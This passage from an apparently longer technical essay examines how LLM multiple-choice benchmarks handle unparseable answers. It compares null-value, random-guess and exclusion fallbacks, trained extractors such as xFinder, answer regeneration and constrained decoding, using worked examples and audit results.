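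| OmniMedVQA | +0.5 (1%) | +1.3 (1.5%) | +1.0 (1%) | +8.3 (39%) | +1.8 (6%) |
| PMC-VQA | +1.5 (4%) | 0.0 (0%) | +0.2 (1%) | +9.7 (61%) | +2.0 (12%) |
| POPE | +1.7 (5%) | 0.0 (0%) | +0.3 (0.3%) | +2.5 (5%) | +0.3 (0.3%) |
| ScienceQA | +6.2 (20%) | +7.0 (23%) | +2.7 (7%) | +11.8 (34%) | +30.3 (84%) |
| MathVista | +0.4 (3%) | +1.1 (3%) | +0.4 (1%) | +1.7 (4%) | +0.7 (4%) |
| MathVision | 0.0 (61%) | 0.0 (56%) | 0.0 (61%) | 0.0 (69%) | 0.0 (54%) |

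The PMC-VQA row excludes points gained or lost when the program overwrote answers it had already parsed. The large ScienceQA effects come mostly from a pattern that rejects brackets, so they depend heavily on how the models formatted their answers.

A fallback can add at most one correct answer per parse failure. Someone who tested only the three models with no failures on MMAD would have no reason to suspect that the fallback mattered.

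How much a fallback adds to a score depends on the fallback rule and the benchmark's questions, as well as on how often parsing fails. Parsing failed at similar rates for Pixtral on MMAD (29%) and Gemma on MMMU (27%), but the fallback added 21.2 points to Pixtral's score and 4.0 to Gemma's. MMAD's questions have two options, and its nearest-option match tends to pick "Yes", which is also the more common correct answer. MMMU's fallback picks at random from more options.

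Dividing the points added by the failure rate gives the share of failures that the program marked correct. For Pixtral on MMAD, this share is about 72%, well above the 50% expected from a coin toss. On PMC-VQA, where most questions have four options, it is about 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Both programs use nearest-option matching, so this method can do better or worse than chance, depending on the wording of the options and on which answers are common.

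On MMAD, the program marked 72% of the human-labeled parse failures correct, although only 17% of them stated the correct answer. Most of these points therefore don't reflect answers that the models gave.

MathVision has the highest failure rates of any benchmark except for Llama's 84% on ScienceQA and Pixtral's 61% on PMC-VQA. Its fallback adds no points because it is already a null value, so the two scores are the same. The zeros are evidence that the program gives no credit for unreadable responses, but the 54% to 69% of responses that it failed to parse may still contain correct answers.

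### Large changes in score, small changes in rank

On MMAD, the choice of fallback changes the gaps between models much more than their order. The table shows scores for the two affected models and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no parse failures. The last column is calculated from the null-value scores and the failure rates.

| Model | Nearest option | Null value | Failures excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
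| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.741 | 0.522 | about 0.83 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.656 | 0.444 | about 0.63 |

Llama trails Qwen3-VL-8B by 9.6 points when missing answers are matched to the nearest option, by 31.5 when they are recorded as a null value, and by about one point when they are excluded. The 31.5-point gap is the relevant one for a factory that needs a verdict on every part, because it can't use a description instead. A researcher who wants to know how well Llama judges defects when it does answer might prefer the scores with exclusion, but Llama may have answered the easier questions, while Qwen3-VL-8B's score covers the full set.

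The order of these three models is the same in every column. Across the audit, Hasan and Lwowski found that changing the fallback alone did not robustly change the ranking. A different model came first on MMMU when missing answers were recorded as null, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

Five models are too few to show that the choice of fallback generally leaves rankings unchanged. On MMAD, the two models with parse failures gained almost the same amount from the fallback, so their relative order was unlikely to change. A model with no parse failures and a true score of 0.65 would rank above Llama if parse failures were recorded as null, but below it if they were matched to the nearest option.

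## Why a random guess misleads and a null value is preferred

A random fallback can reverse the order of two models, and a little algebra shows when. Let a now stand for a model's accuracy on the responses that parse, leaving the failures out of the count. Those responses make up a share 1 − f of the total and contribute (1 − f)a to the score. The failures contribute f times g, where g is the average credit that the fallback gives to a failure:

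score = (1 − f)a + f·g

With a null value, g is 0 and the score is (1 − f)a. With a random fallback, each pick matches the answer key with probability 1/k, so the expected score is (1 − f)a + f/k. Excluding failures from the count gives a score of a, the same as setting g equal to a. An evaluator who excludes failures therefore treats them as if the model would have answered them correctly at its usual rate.

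Two hypothetical models, X and Y, take a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions. Model X has 600 correct answers and 50 parse failures, while Model Y has 560 correct answers and 300 parse failures.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among parsed responses | 600 of 950 | 560 of 700 |
| Score with a null value | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Expected score with a random fallback | 61.25 | 63.5 |
| Score with exclusion | 63.2 | 80.0 |

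X leads Y by 4 points with a null value and trails by 2.25 with a random fallback. Random picks add about 75 correct answers to Y's total and about 12.5 to X's, though neither model gave those answers. Y was right on 80% of the questions it answered readably, so it may still be the better model for some purposes, but the random fallback puts it ahead because it failed to give a readable answer six times as often as X.

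The bonus from random guessing shrinks as the number of options grows. With the same counts on yes-or-no questions, random picks would raise Y to 71.0 and X to 62.5. With ten options, Y would score 59.0 and X 60.5, so X would stay ahead. Random picks would put Y ahead of X only on questions with six or fewer options.

### Luck in a single draw

The expected score is an average over many draws, but a published score comes from one. Each random pick succeeds with probability 1/k, which gives it a variance of (1/k)(1 − 1/k). There are fN picks among N responses, and dividing the number of lucky ones by N gives a score variance of

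f(1/k)(1 − 1/k) / N

For Y, the variance is 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.75 points. X's standard deviation is only 0.31 points. Two evaluators with the same 1,000 responses and different seeds could easily publish scores for Y that are a point apart. Even with this noise, Y would score higher than X in more than 99% of draws.

In the MMMU results from Hasan and Lwowski's audit, the actual gains from the random fallback differed from the predicted gains. Gemma had a parse-failure rate of 27%, so with four options the formula predicts a gain of 6.75 points, but the actual gain was 4.0. Llama had a lower failure rate of 21%, for which the formula predicts 5.25 points, but it gained 8.7, more than twice as much as Gemma.

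These gaps are about what chance would produce in a small sample. The five models' gains on MMMU correspond to 6, 1, 7, 4 and 13 questions out of 150, so the sample was probably that size. The standard deviation would then be about 1.8 points for Gemma and 1.6 for Llama, which would put Gemma's random draw 1.5 standard deviations below its expected value and Llama's about two above. Among five models, one draw like Llama's is not surprising. Even so, the order of the models on MMMU changes when Hasan and Lwowski replace the single draw with its expected value.

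Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable, but the score still depends partly on luck. If a program seeds its random generator only once, at the start, each guess also depends on how many guesses came before it. Suppose a developer improves the parser so that it can now read the response to question 10. Every later response that fails to parse then gets a different draw, and marks can change on questions where neither the response nor its parsing has changed.

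A large benchmark averages out most of this noise but does not remove the bonus. Vals AI (2026), which benchmarks commercial models, lists MMLU-Pro scores of 92.38% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91.59% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.50% for Claude Fable 5. On ten-option questions, a random fallback would add 0.1 points on average to the score of a model with a 1% failure rate, with a standard deviation of less than 0.03 points over 12,000 questions. That bonus is slightly larger than the 0.09-point gap between second and third place. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

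### Broken output that looks like a weak model

Suppose a bug in a prompt template makes a model return an empty string for every question. If the scorer records each missing answer as null, the model scores zero, and anyone who sees the score will look for the bug. If the scorer picks randomly from four options instead, the model scores about 25% and appears not to know the subject. On yes-or-no questions, it scores about 50%.

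Real models can score near chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports that the two smaller models, Mathstral and LLaMA, scored 21.94% and 31.01% on the multiple-choice questions, neither significantly better than guessing. The study marked these questions by exact match on the final answer. If its scoring program had picked random options after parse failures, a formatting fault could have produced the same two scores, and readers could not have ruled that out.

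The damage is worse in the records for individual questions. If Y's stored responses are scored twice with different seeds, the two marks for a parse failure on a four-option question will differ with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375. About 112 of the 1,000 marks would change even though the responses stayed the same. These changes would feed into any test that compares two models by counting the questions only one of them got right.

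Random guesses also mislead methods that estimate how hard each question is. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recommend several techniques from educational testing, including item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They want to use it to build harder tests. Random guesses would work against that purpose because parse failures often occur on hard questions, and a quarter of those failures would count as correct answers.

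### Where the chance level lies

To check whether a random fallback scores unreadable responses at the chance level, an evaluator has to calculate that level correctly when questions have different numbers of options. The chance level is the average of 1/k over the questions, where k is the number of options for each question. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, a random guesser will get 30% right on average. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, which is six, would incorrectly give 16.7%.

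In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out to the maintainers of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard that 17% of MMLU-Pro's test questions have three to nine options instead of ten. The chance level is therefore between 10.2% and 14.0%, depending on how many options those questions have.

The script in *MMLU on GPT* (2024), a blog post, picks a random letter from A to J whenever its pattern fails to find an answer, however many options the question has. On a four-option question, six of those letters match no option, so the guess is right one time in ten instead of one in four. Unreadable responses therefore score 10% across the benchmark, a little below what guessing among the listed options would give. The script prints a message each time it guesses, so a user can count the failures.

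The leaderboard's problem was normalization, which rescales scores so that the chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If S is the raw score and c the chance level, the normalized score is

(S − c) / (1 − c)

The leaderboard set the chance level, c, to 0.10 for all of MMLU-Pro. This turns a raw score of 50% into 44.4%, but if the true chance level were 14%, the corrected score should be 41.9%. A member of the leaderboard's staff replied that they had assumed ten options for consistency and agreed that this didn't fit every question.

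ekurtic proposed normalizing each group of questions with the same number of options separately and then averaging the groups. That needs weights. There are eight possible groups, from three options to ten, and a plain average of eight groups would give seven-eighths of the weight to 17% of the questions. When another commenter raised the matter, ekurtic favored counting every question equally. The staff welcomed the idea, but they later closed the discussion for inactivity.

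### How exams treat a blank

Exam boards faced the problem of guessing long before anyone tested a language model. One traditional answer, called correction for guessing, subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank:

corrected score = R − W / (k − 1)

With four options, the score is R − W/3, where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. A candidate who guesses at random gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, which averages to zero, the same as leaving the question blank.

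If the exam correction treats parse failures as blanks, X gets 600 − 350/3, or about 483, and Y gets 560 − 140/3, or about 513, so Y leads again. The corrected score divided by N equals the expected random-fallback score after normalization. For Y, (0.635 − 0.25) / 0.75 is about 0.513. The exam correction therefore removes the noise and the invented choices, but it still ranks models as a random fallback would on average.

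Balepur and colleagues recommend scoring methods that curb guessing. Penalizing wrong answers makes sense for exam candidates, who know the rule and can leave a question blank when they expect a guess to score worse. But Pixtral wasn't choosing to leave a question blank when it described a photograph of a machine part instead of giving a letter. Most benchmark prompts also don't mention a penalty for wrong answers, so the model has no information about the penalty when it answers.

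A test can let models decline to answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) includes questions with no valid option. The instructions allow for this possibility and set a penalty of −1 for choosing an option anyway. Declining is then the right answer, and the scoring program has to recognize it as correct. The study therefore counts unfinished responses and badly formatted ones separately.

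### What a stored null value makes possible

If an evaluator publishes the null-value score with f and k, readers can add f/k to get the expected score with a random fallback, or divide by 1 − f to get the score with exclusion. They can't work backward from a random-fallback score, because a score of 63.5% could belong to Y or to a model with no parse failures and 635 correct answers. This is a stronger reason to prefer the null value than any claim that an unreadable response deserves zero credit.

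Readers can't make these conversions if answers are marked with the pattern that Vals AI prints for MMLU-Pro. The pattern can match only the letter B, presumably the correct answer to the example question, so a wrong letter and a missing one get the same mark, as they do with exact match.

A study of statistics exams, also titled *Beyond Accuracy* but unrelated to the audio benchmark, handles missing answers better. It tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice questions and used two codes when there was no answer. One marks responses in which the model recognized that it lacked some information, most often because it couldn't interpret an image. The other marks cases where a server error or content filter prevented any response. Both count as wrong, and the study reports how common each was by model and exam.

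Stored null values also let an evaluator rerun only the questions that need it. In the MMLU-Pro repository, Wang and colleagues provide a script whose `--rerun-unknown` setting reruns questions that received no answer earlier. Another setting, `--retry_wrong`, retries questions the model got wrong, and the sample command sets it to 2. Wang and colleagues describe it as useful for testing, among other things. These retries shouldn't count toward a published score, because retrying only wrong answers gives the model extra chances. If they did count, a model that guessed at random among ten options would score about 27% after two retries.

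F1 has no category for a null value, so a benchmark that uses it also needs a rule for counting one. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests language models on grammar and translation, asks yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains an error. Fewer than 0.03% of the responses remained unclassified, all of them empty. *M-GATE* counts an empty response as a false negative if the text has an error and as a false positive if it doesn't, so empty responses always lower the score.

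### Correct answers that a null value loses

A null value gives a model too little credit when its answer was right but in a form the parser couldn't read. In MMAD, the factory-inspection benchmark, 17% of the human-labeled parse failures were responses that gave the correct answer in words.

The correct value of g for these responses is therefore about 0.17. A null value sets g to 0, a coin toss between the two options would set it to 0.5, and MMAD's nearest-option match set it to 0.72. Pixtral failed to give a letter on 29% of the questions. If g is also about 0.17 for Pixtral, a null value makes its score about 5 points too low, a coin toss would make it about 10 points too high, and MMAD's rule would inflate it even more.

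The models probably differ in a way the 17% doesn't show. Hasan and Lwowski had labels for 65 responses from each model, including ten that parsed cleanly. Llama gave the correct option in 23 of its 65 and Pixtral in only 11. A null value therefore probably discards more correct answers from Llama, although both models' scores fall by about the same amount when it replaces the nearest-option match. The nearest-option match gave Pixtral 40 undeserved points and missed none of its correct answers, while it gave Llama 25 undeserved points and missed 4 correct answers.

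A random guess is sometimes closer to the truth than a null value. If q is the share of failures that contain the correct answer, the null value is off by q per failure and the random fallback by the difference between 1/k and q, where k is the number of options. The null value is therefore closer only when q is below 1/(2k), which is 25% for two options, 12.5% for four and 5% for ten. MMAD's 17% meets this condition. Llama-3 3B's results on MMLU-Pro do not, because about 30% of its parse failures contained a correct answer, which is closer to the 10% credit from random guessing than to zero.

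Accuracy alone therefore does not justify the null value in this case. Random picks would improve Llama-3 3B's total, but without reading its answers any better. Because they ignore what the model wrote, nine in ten of its correct but unreadable answers would still count as wrong, and one in ten of its other failures would count as right. When q is that high, the parser needs fixing, and an evaluator will find this out sooner if the failures are recorded as null values.

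Changing the question format can also recover some lost answers. *AusClinBench*, a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, found that exact match had been rejecting answers such as "the entire limb" because the key was `entire_limb`. The options were then listed in the prompt for the affected questions, and every model was run again. In runs where the prompt didn't include the relevant rule, scores rose by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. Part of the gain may come from the new format, since recognizing an answer in a list is easier than producing one. According to the paper, the data can't separate this effect from the recovery of wrongly rejected answers.

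### Scores below chance

With a null value, a model can score below chance, which some people find hard to accept in an accuracy figure. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from AQUA-RAT, a five-option algebra benchmark where chance is 20%, and marked extraction failures as incorrect. Mistral-7B scored 6.5% when it answered directly and 13.0% when it reasoned first. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.0% when it answered directly and 14.5% when it reasoned first.

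Mistral's 6.5% is absurd as a measure of algebra, but it is a useful warning that answer extraction failed. If at least 20% of the model's readable answers were right, then 1 − f can be at most 0.065/0.20, so at least two-thirds of its responses must have failed to parse. If exactly 20% were right, a random fallback would have raised the score to an unremarkable 20%.

Llama's fall from 29.0% to 14.5% is harder to interpret. Reasoning may have led the model to worse answers, or its longer responses may have hit the 512-token limit or ended without a clear letter. Vera recognizes this problem and argues for reporting the share of responses with a valid option alongside accuracy, but the paper's main results table omits that share, so either explanation could be right.

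Normalizing scores so that chance is 0 makes low scores look even stranger, turning Mistral's 6.5% into −16.9%. With five options, a model then loses a quarter of a point for a parse failure, the same as for a wrong answer under the exam correction, although an exam candidate would lose nothing for a blank. Anyone who normalizes null-value scores should expect some negative ones and leave them negative, since rounding them up to zero would hide the parse failures again.

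### Knowledge and honesty without a letter

A model may be able to identify the correct option even when its response gives no single answer. Hasan and Lwowski ran a rough test of this on the MMAD responses in which the human reader had found no single answer, checking which option the model had assigned the higher probability. For Pixtral, it was the correct option in 26 of 52 cases, exactly the number expected by chance. For Llama, it was the correct option in 24 of 34, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.024). Llama may therefore have identified the correct option in some cases where its response rambled, but the test found no evidence of this for Pixtral.

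As Hasan and Lwowski say, the test is weak because the probability of a single token can reflect a bias toward that token instead of an assessment of the question. On OmniMedVQA, a benchmark of medical images, Llama gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 questions, though "A" was correct on only 29% of them. Llama scored 40.3% with likelihood scoring and 56.5% with the benchmark's nearest-option match. So an evaluator can't expect a fairer score from filling in missing answers with the model's most probable letter.

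A null value favors models that guess over models that say they can't answer. *JMed48k*, the Japanese medical benchmark, removed the figures from some exam questions to see how much models relied on them. Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes left the answer empty and explained that the figure was missing, and *JMed48k* marks these replies wrong. A model that ignored the missing figure and guessed would have gained a few points.

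A random fallback would remove that advantage on average, which is probably the strongest argument for it. But it would give the same average credit to a sensible refusal, a cut-off response and an empty string. Evaluators who care about candor would do better to count refusals separately, as the statistics-exam study does, or to announce a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt.

### The bias in leaving failures out

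Exclusion avoids penalizing a model for its format, but it assumes that the failures resemble the other responses, which is often untrue. Suppose Y's 300 failures were mostly hard questions on which it ran out of tokens, and that it would have got 30% of them right with a higher token limit. It would have scored 65% if every response had been readable, but exclusion reports 80%. *JMed48k* keeps non-answers in the count partly because a model could otherwise raise its apparent accuracy by abstaining on difficult questions.

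In extreme cases, exclusion leaves almost nothing to score. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* reports that, on questions without a valid option, more than 96% of responses were eligible for scoring for most models, but only 5.13% were for one model. For another, 60.41% of responses were incomplete and 39.48% had an invalid format, which left 0.12% to score. An accuracy figure calculated from so few responses would mean nothing, but readers could not tell that from the percentage alone.

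Publishing the number of excluded responses lets readers work out the lowest and highest scores a model could have received. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports the number of unscored answers beside each model's accuracy. If all the failures would have been wrong, the score is (1 − f)a, and if all would have been right, it is (1 − f)a + f. X's score then lies between 60% and 65% and Y's between 56% and 86%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these results which model would have done better if every response had been readable.

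Readers also need to know which responses an "adjusted" score leaves out. chigkim's *Ollama-MMLU-Pro* adapts the MMLU-Pro script to run on other software and keeps its random fallback so that scores stay comparable. It prints the number of random guesses, the number that were correct, and an "Adjusted Score Without Random Guesses". This score uses exclusion, although its name suggests a null-value score. The script subtracts the correct guesses from the correct answers and all the guesses from the total. If 75 of Y's 300 guesses were correct, the script would print a total score of 63.5% and an adjusted score of 80.0%. A user would have to calculate the null-value score by subtracting the 75 correct guesses from the 635 correct answers and dividing by all 1,000 questions, which gives 56.0%.

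## Using a second model call to read the answer

When the parser can't read a correct answer and returns a null value, the answer counts as wrong. Evaluators can recover many of these answers by making a second call, to the same model or a different one, after the response is complete. There are four common ways to do this.

| Method | What the second call receives | What it returns | What happens to an undecided response |
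|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The question, options and response | An option, or "no answer" if the evaluator allows it | Depends on the instructions |
| Answer regeneration | The prompt and the model's own response, followed by "Answer:" | An option | Always gets an option |
| Constrained decoding | The same text, with only valid labels allowed as output | An option | Always gets an option |
| Judge | The response and the answer key | Right or wrong | Usually marked wrong, with no separate record |

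A second model call can return an answer where a parser finds none, but the model may never have given that answer. If a response ends "So it must be C" and the second call returns C, the call has recovered a choice the model already made. If the response ends "It could be B or C", the model hasn't chosen yet, so a second call that returns C produces a new choice, and the benchmark is again scoring a guess.

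Letting the extractor return "no answer" makes a large difference on MMAD, where 77% of the human-labeled parse failures didn't commit to an option. Suppose an extractor reads every committed answer perfectly. If it must also pick one of the two options for the uncommitted responses, and half of those guesses are right, it will mark about 55% of the failures correct. If it can return "no answer" for them instead, it will mark only 17% correct.

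### Trained extractors

An extractor reads the response and returns the option the model chose, without seeing the answer key. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do only this. They first defined an answer as a sentence that names an option, puts it after a phrase such as "the answer is", or restates the question with the option filled in. If several sentences qualify, the extractor should take the one that follows the reasoning, or return "[No valid answer]" if there is no reasoning.

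To train their extractor, Yu and colleagues collected responses from more than ten language models and had GPT-4 label the 26,900 training examples twice, with different prompts. People relabeled every example where the two labels differed, and all the mathematics questions. In half of the letter-option questions, the researchers added or removed options so that the extractor wouldn't learn to expect a fixed number.

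The table gives results for letter-option questions from tasks that were not in the training data. The first column shows the percentage of responses from which each method extracted the same option as human annotators, and the second shows the percentage it graded correctly.

| Method | Right option extracted | Right mark given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass patterns | 77.5 | 87.4 |
| LM Evaluation Harness patterns | 65.9 | 81.2 |
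| UltraEval patterns | 59.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4 | 65.8 | 90.2 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.5 | 97.5 |

The second column is higher because some extraction errors don't change the mark. If the key is A and the model chose D, a program that extracts B still marks the response wrong. For GPT-4, the two figures come from separate tests, one in which it extracted the answer and one in which it judged the response against the key.

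xFinder was also cheap to run. The smaller version took about 10 seconds to process 200 letter-option questions on one graphics card, while JudgeLM-33B, a model trained to judge responses, took 522 seconds on two.

GPT-4's 65.8% is surprisingly low for a task that people find easy. Part of the gap is probably because xFinder learned what counts as an answer from thousands of examples, while GPT-4 was given only a prompt. Newer models can do much better with instructions alone, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it labeled MMAD responses in Hasan and Lwowski's audit. It agreed with the human reader less often on PMC-VQA, but nearly all the disagreements were about whether a response gave no answer or contradicted itself, and neither kind of response earns a point.

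Even xFinder gave the wrong mark on more than 2% of the letter-option questions. That error rate is much lower than those of the pattern-based programs, but many published comparisons depend on gaps of a percentage point or less.

### Calling a general model when the patterns fail

Many evaluators still extract answers with patterns and call a model only for responses the patterns can't parse. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* does this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model not specially trained for extraction. This saves money when the patterns can parse most responses, but the instructions in the second call determine what happens to a response that contains no answer.

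*LEMON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about instructional videos, asks GPT-4o to "infer the most probable choice" when pattern matching finds no answer in a response. This makes sense when the response describes an option without naming it, but when the response contains no choice, GPT-4o has to guess what the evaluated model would have said. *LEMON* marks the response wrong if GPT-4o doesn't produce a valid option either, but a model asked for the most probable choice will seldom decline to give one.

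*QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a synthetic corpus for training models on science and mathematics, uses a stricter prompt. The extractor should take only what the candidate "actually wrote as their final answer", and if the response includes a correction, it should use the corrected answer. Separate outputs, including `NO_ANSWER`, cover responses that give several answers without settling on one and responses that give no clear letter. The extractor should also not take an answer from any new question that the model has made up, since base models often continue the text with another exam question after answering the first.

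An evaluator can treat these outputs as null values. *LEMON*'s prompt lowers the reported parse-failure rate, but it mixes recovered answers with guesses, and evaluators can separate the two only by reading the responses.

A high extraction rate is therefore weak evidence that an extractor works. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to commercial models through their APIs and their public chat websites. Their pipeline used patterns backed by GPT-4o-mini to extract multiple-choice and numerical answers, and it found an answer in 99.9% of responses. Their manual check, in which annotators agreed with the extractor on 98.7% of 1,280 items, is much more informative.

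For most benchmarks, though, the annotators reviewed only responses from the lowest-scoring runs that the pipeline had marked wrong or couldn't extract an answer from. This is a good way to find correct answers that the extractor missed, but it can't detect when the extractor guesses an option the model didn't choose and that option happens to match the key. Detecting those guesses requires reviewing responses marked correct as well.

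Calling the second model only after a parse failure also leaves marking errors uncorrected in responses that did parse. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured this with a trained judge, a small model that marks a response right or wrong. On multiple-choice benchmarks, their patterns with exact match marked 88.8% of responses correctly. Using the judge only when the patterns failed raised this to 90.5%, while using it on every response raised it to 97.7%. Most of the errors were matching errors in responses that had parsed, so the fallback judge was not called on them. A parser that extracts the letter properly would leave fewer of these errors, but if it took a stray "I" for an option, the second model would still not be called.

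The second call can still make a poor fallback almost irrelevant. MathVista has a model extract the answer before its program looks for the nearest option. When Hasan and Lwowski skipped the extraction and applied the nearest-option fallback to the raw responses, the fallback added 10 spurious points. When they ran the extraction step on a local model, it added only 0.9. They conclude that the remedy is a competent parser rather than a different fallback.

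That is good advice, but the smaller effect shows only that few responses still reached the fallback. Hasan and Lwowski had no human labels for MathVista, so they could not check whether the extracted answers matched those the models gave. An extractor that picked an arbitrary answer whenever a response was unclear would reduce the fallback's effect just as much.

### Free reasoning and readable answers

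Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a second call can help more when the prompt doesn't request a fixed closing sentence. The harness's patterns extracted the right letter from 85.0% of a set of responses to prompts that requested one, but from 65.9% of the responses in the table above, where the prompts did not. The smaller xFinder's accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 94.8%. The questions and some of the models also differed between the two sets, so the closing sentence may not explain the whole drop.

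Requiring the model to reply with only a letter would remove the need for an extractor, but it can lower accuracy. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between format constraints, which make an answer easier to extract, and free text, which lets the model reason better. One of their examples asks what a desert environment is like, and the correct option is C, "arid and parched". Under a constrained prompt, the model wrongly answers "D", and pattern matching, likelihood scoring, xFinder and a human reader all record D. When it can write freely, the model describes low rainfall and dry conditions and concludes that the most probable answer "may be C". The human reader and xFinder record C, pattern matching extracts no answer, and likelihood scoring picks A.

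The model answers incorrectly under the constrained prompt, and every scoring method reads the same wrong answer. Under the free prompt it answers correctly, but two of the three automatic methods miss the answer. Agreement between scoring methods is therefore a poor reason to choose a prompt, although one example can't show how often this happens.

Molfese and colleagues compared these methods with human judgments. They found that the traditional methods, which use patterns or likelihoods, often underestimate what models can do. Extractors based on language models did not entirely solve the problem, because they made systematic errors.

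Systematic errors are worse than occasional slips because they can affect some models much more than others. Suppose a model's reasoning supports B but its last line says "The answer is C." By xFinder's definition, the answer is C. An extractor that follows the reasoning instead would return B, correcting the model's mistake. If one model often contradicts itself this way and another doesn't, that extractor will raise only the first model's score. An evaluator can test for this by writing a few dozen contradictory responses and checking what the extractor returns.

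Molfese and colleagues labeled refusals and cut-off responses as non-answers. Hasan and Lwowski point out that the study recorded these as misses and did not examine how different fallback rules would have scored them. Its results are therefore much more informative about how well each method reads an answer than about what it does when there is none.

### Answer regeneration

Jo and colleagues propose asking the tested model to finish its response. They give it the original prompt and everything it wrote, add "Answer:", and turn off its reasoning mode. For multiple-choice questions, they then compare the probabilities of the option letters. This applies likelihood scoring after the model has reasoned, and the added "Answer:" provides a fixed position for comparing the probabilities, which a long response otherwise lacks. Kojima and colleagues used a second call in much the same way, but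 they searched its output for a letter.

A second model call needs no patterns, and it can handle responses that pattern matching often gets wrong. These include responses where the model switches answers and responses to questions where the task is to pick the incorrect option. The second call can handle both because its input includes the full reasoning.

The table shows MMLU scores for five models. The first row uses whichever extraction rule worked best for each model, and the next three use regeneration. The last row shows the most points that regeneration could have added by correctly answering every question on which the model never finished reasoning. It is calculated from the share of these responses and the best rule's accuracy on them.

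| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best extraction rule | 82.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Regeneration by the same model | 87.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| Regeneration by Qwen3-0.6B | 86.3 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
| Regeneration by Qwen3-32B | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 82.6 |
| Most that unfinished responses could add | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

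Regeneration by the same model beat the best rule by 1.2 to 5.0 points. It also ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which Jo and colleagues again take as a good sign. On MMLU-Pro, the gains over the harness's built-in rule ranged from 0.3 points for R1-Llama-8B to 8.1 points for R1-Qwen3-8B.

Regeneration can raise a score by reading answers more accurately or by eliciting new ones. To test which was happening, Jo and colleagues took 300 responses from three of the models, all cases where regeneration and the extraction rule disagreed, and labeled by hand the answer each model had reached in its reasoning. Regeneration matched these labels far more often than the rule did, which is good evidence that many of the extra points come from answers the models had already reached.

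However, the comparison leaves out responses in which the model gave no definite answer or gave several. Regeneration is most likely to produce a new choice in those cases, so the comparison can't show how often that happens.

The last row of the table suggests that unfinished responses alone could account for the whole gain for four of the five models. For Qwen3-32B, they could explain at most 1.8 of the 5.0 points gained. Jo and colleagues present the ability to answer from unfinished reasoning as an advantage, and it's useful for estimating what a model would have said with more time. But if a model ran out of tokens before choosing, the option it picks after "Answer:" is a new answer, and a benchmark that limits response length to test efficiency shouldn't credit it.

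Changing the model that makes the second call helps show where the answers come from. With Qwen3-0.6B as the regenerator, scores are within about a point of those in the row above. Qwen3-0.6B has less than a tenth of the parameters of any of the five tested models and is unlikely to be able to answer many questions that they can't, so most of the information must come from the reasoning it was given. With Qwen3-32B as the regenerator, R1-Llama-8B's score rises by another 3.3 points. The larger model may be better at extracting answers from the reasoning, but it may also be adding knowledge of its own.

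Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, which avoids crediting one model with another's knowledge. A poor regenerator can also lower the score. When R1-Qwen3-8B read Qwen3-14B's reasoning, the score was 81.0, 2.8 points below the score with the best extraction rule.

They acknowledge that the regenerated answer sometimes differs from one that the model stated explicitly. The extra call also costs money, and comparing the probabilities of plain letters can miss a model's preference for a form such as a bold "A". They also checked the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Among the responses on which the methods disagreed, regeneration was correct in 16.3% and the extraction rule in 6.1%, so both were wrong in more than three-quarters of these cases.

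An evaluator could run a parser first, use regeneration only where the parser fails, and record which method supplied each answer. Readers could then include or exclude the regenerated answers. The record wouldn't show which answers the parser had misread, so the evaluator would still have to check a sample of the parsed answers.

### Forcing a valid label

Constrained decoding guarantees a readable answer by giving zero probability, at each step, to every token that can't lead to a valid label. If the only valid outputs are A, B, C and D, the model has to produce one of them.

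With single-letter labels and greedy decoding, constrained decoding gives the same result as likelihood scoring at the same position. Suppose a model assigns 0.2% to "A", 0.1% to "B", less to the other letters, and nearly all the rest to "The", the start of a description of the picture. Constrained decoding records A, even though A was only slightly more probable than B and the model would have written "The" without the constraint.

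*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) tests a way to make small models reason at greater length by altering their key-value cache. Its parser compares each response with the option texts in several stages. If none of these stages finds a match, it makes a second model call with constrained decoding.

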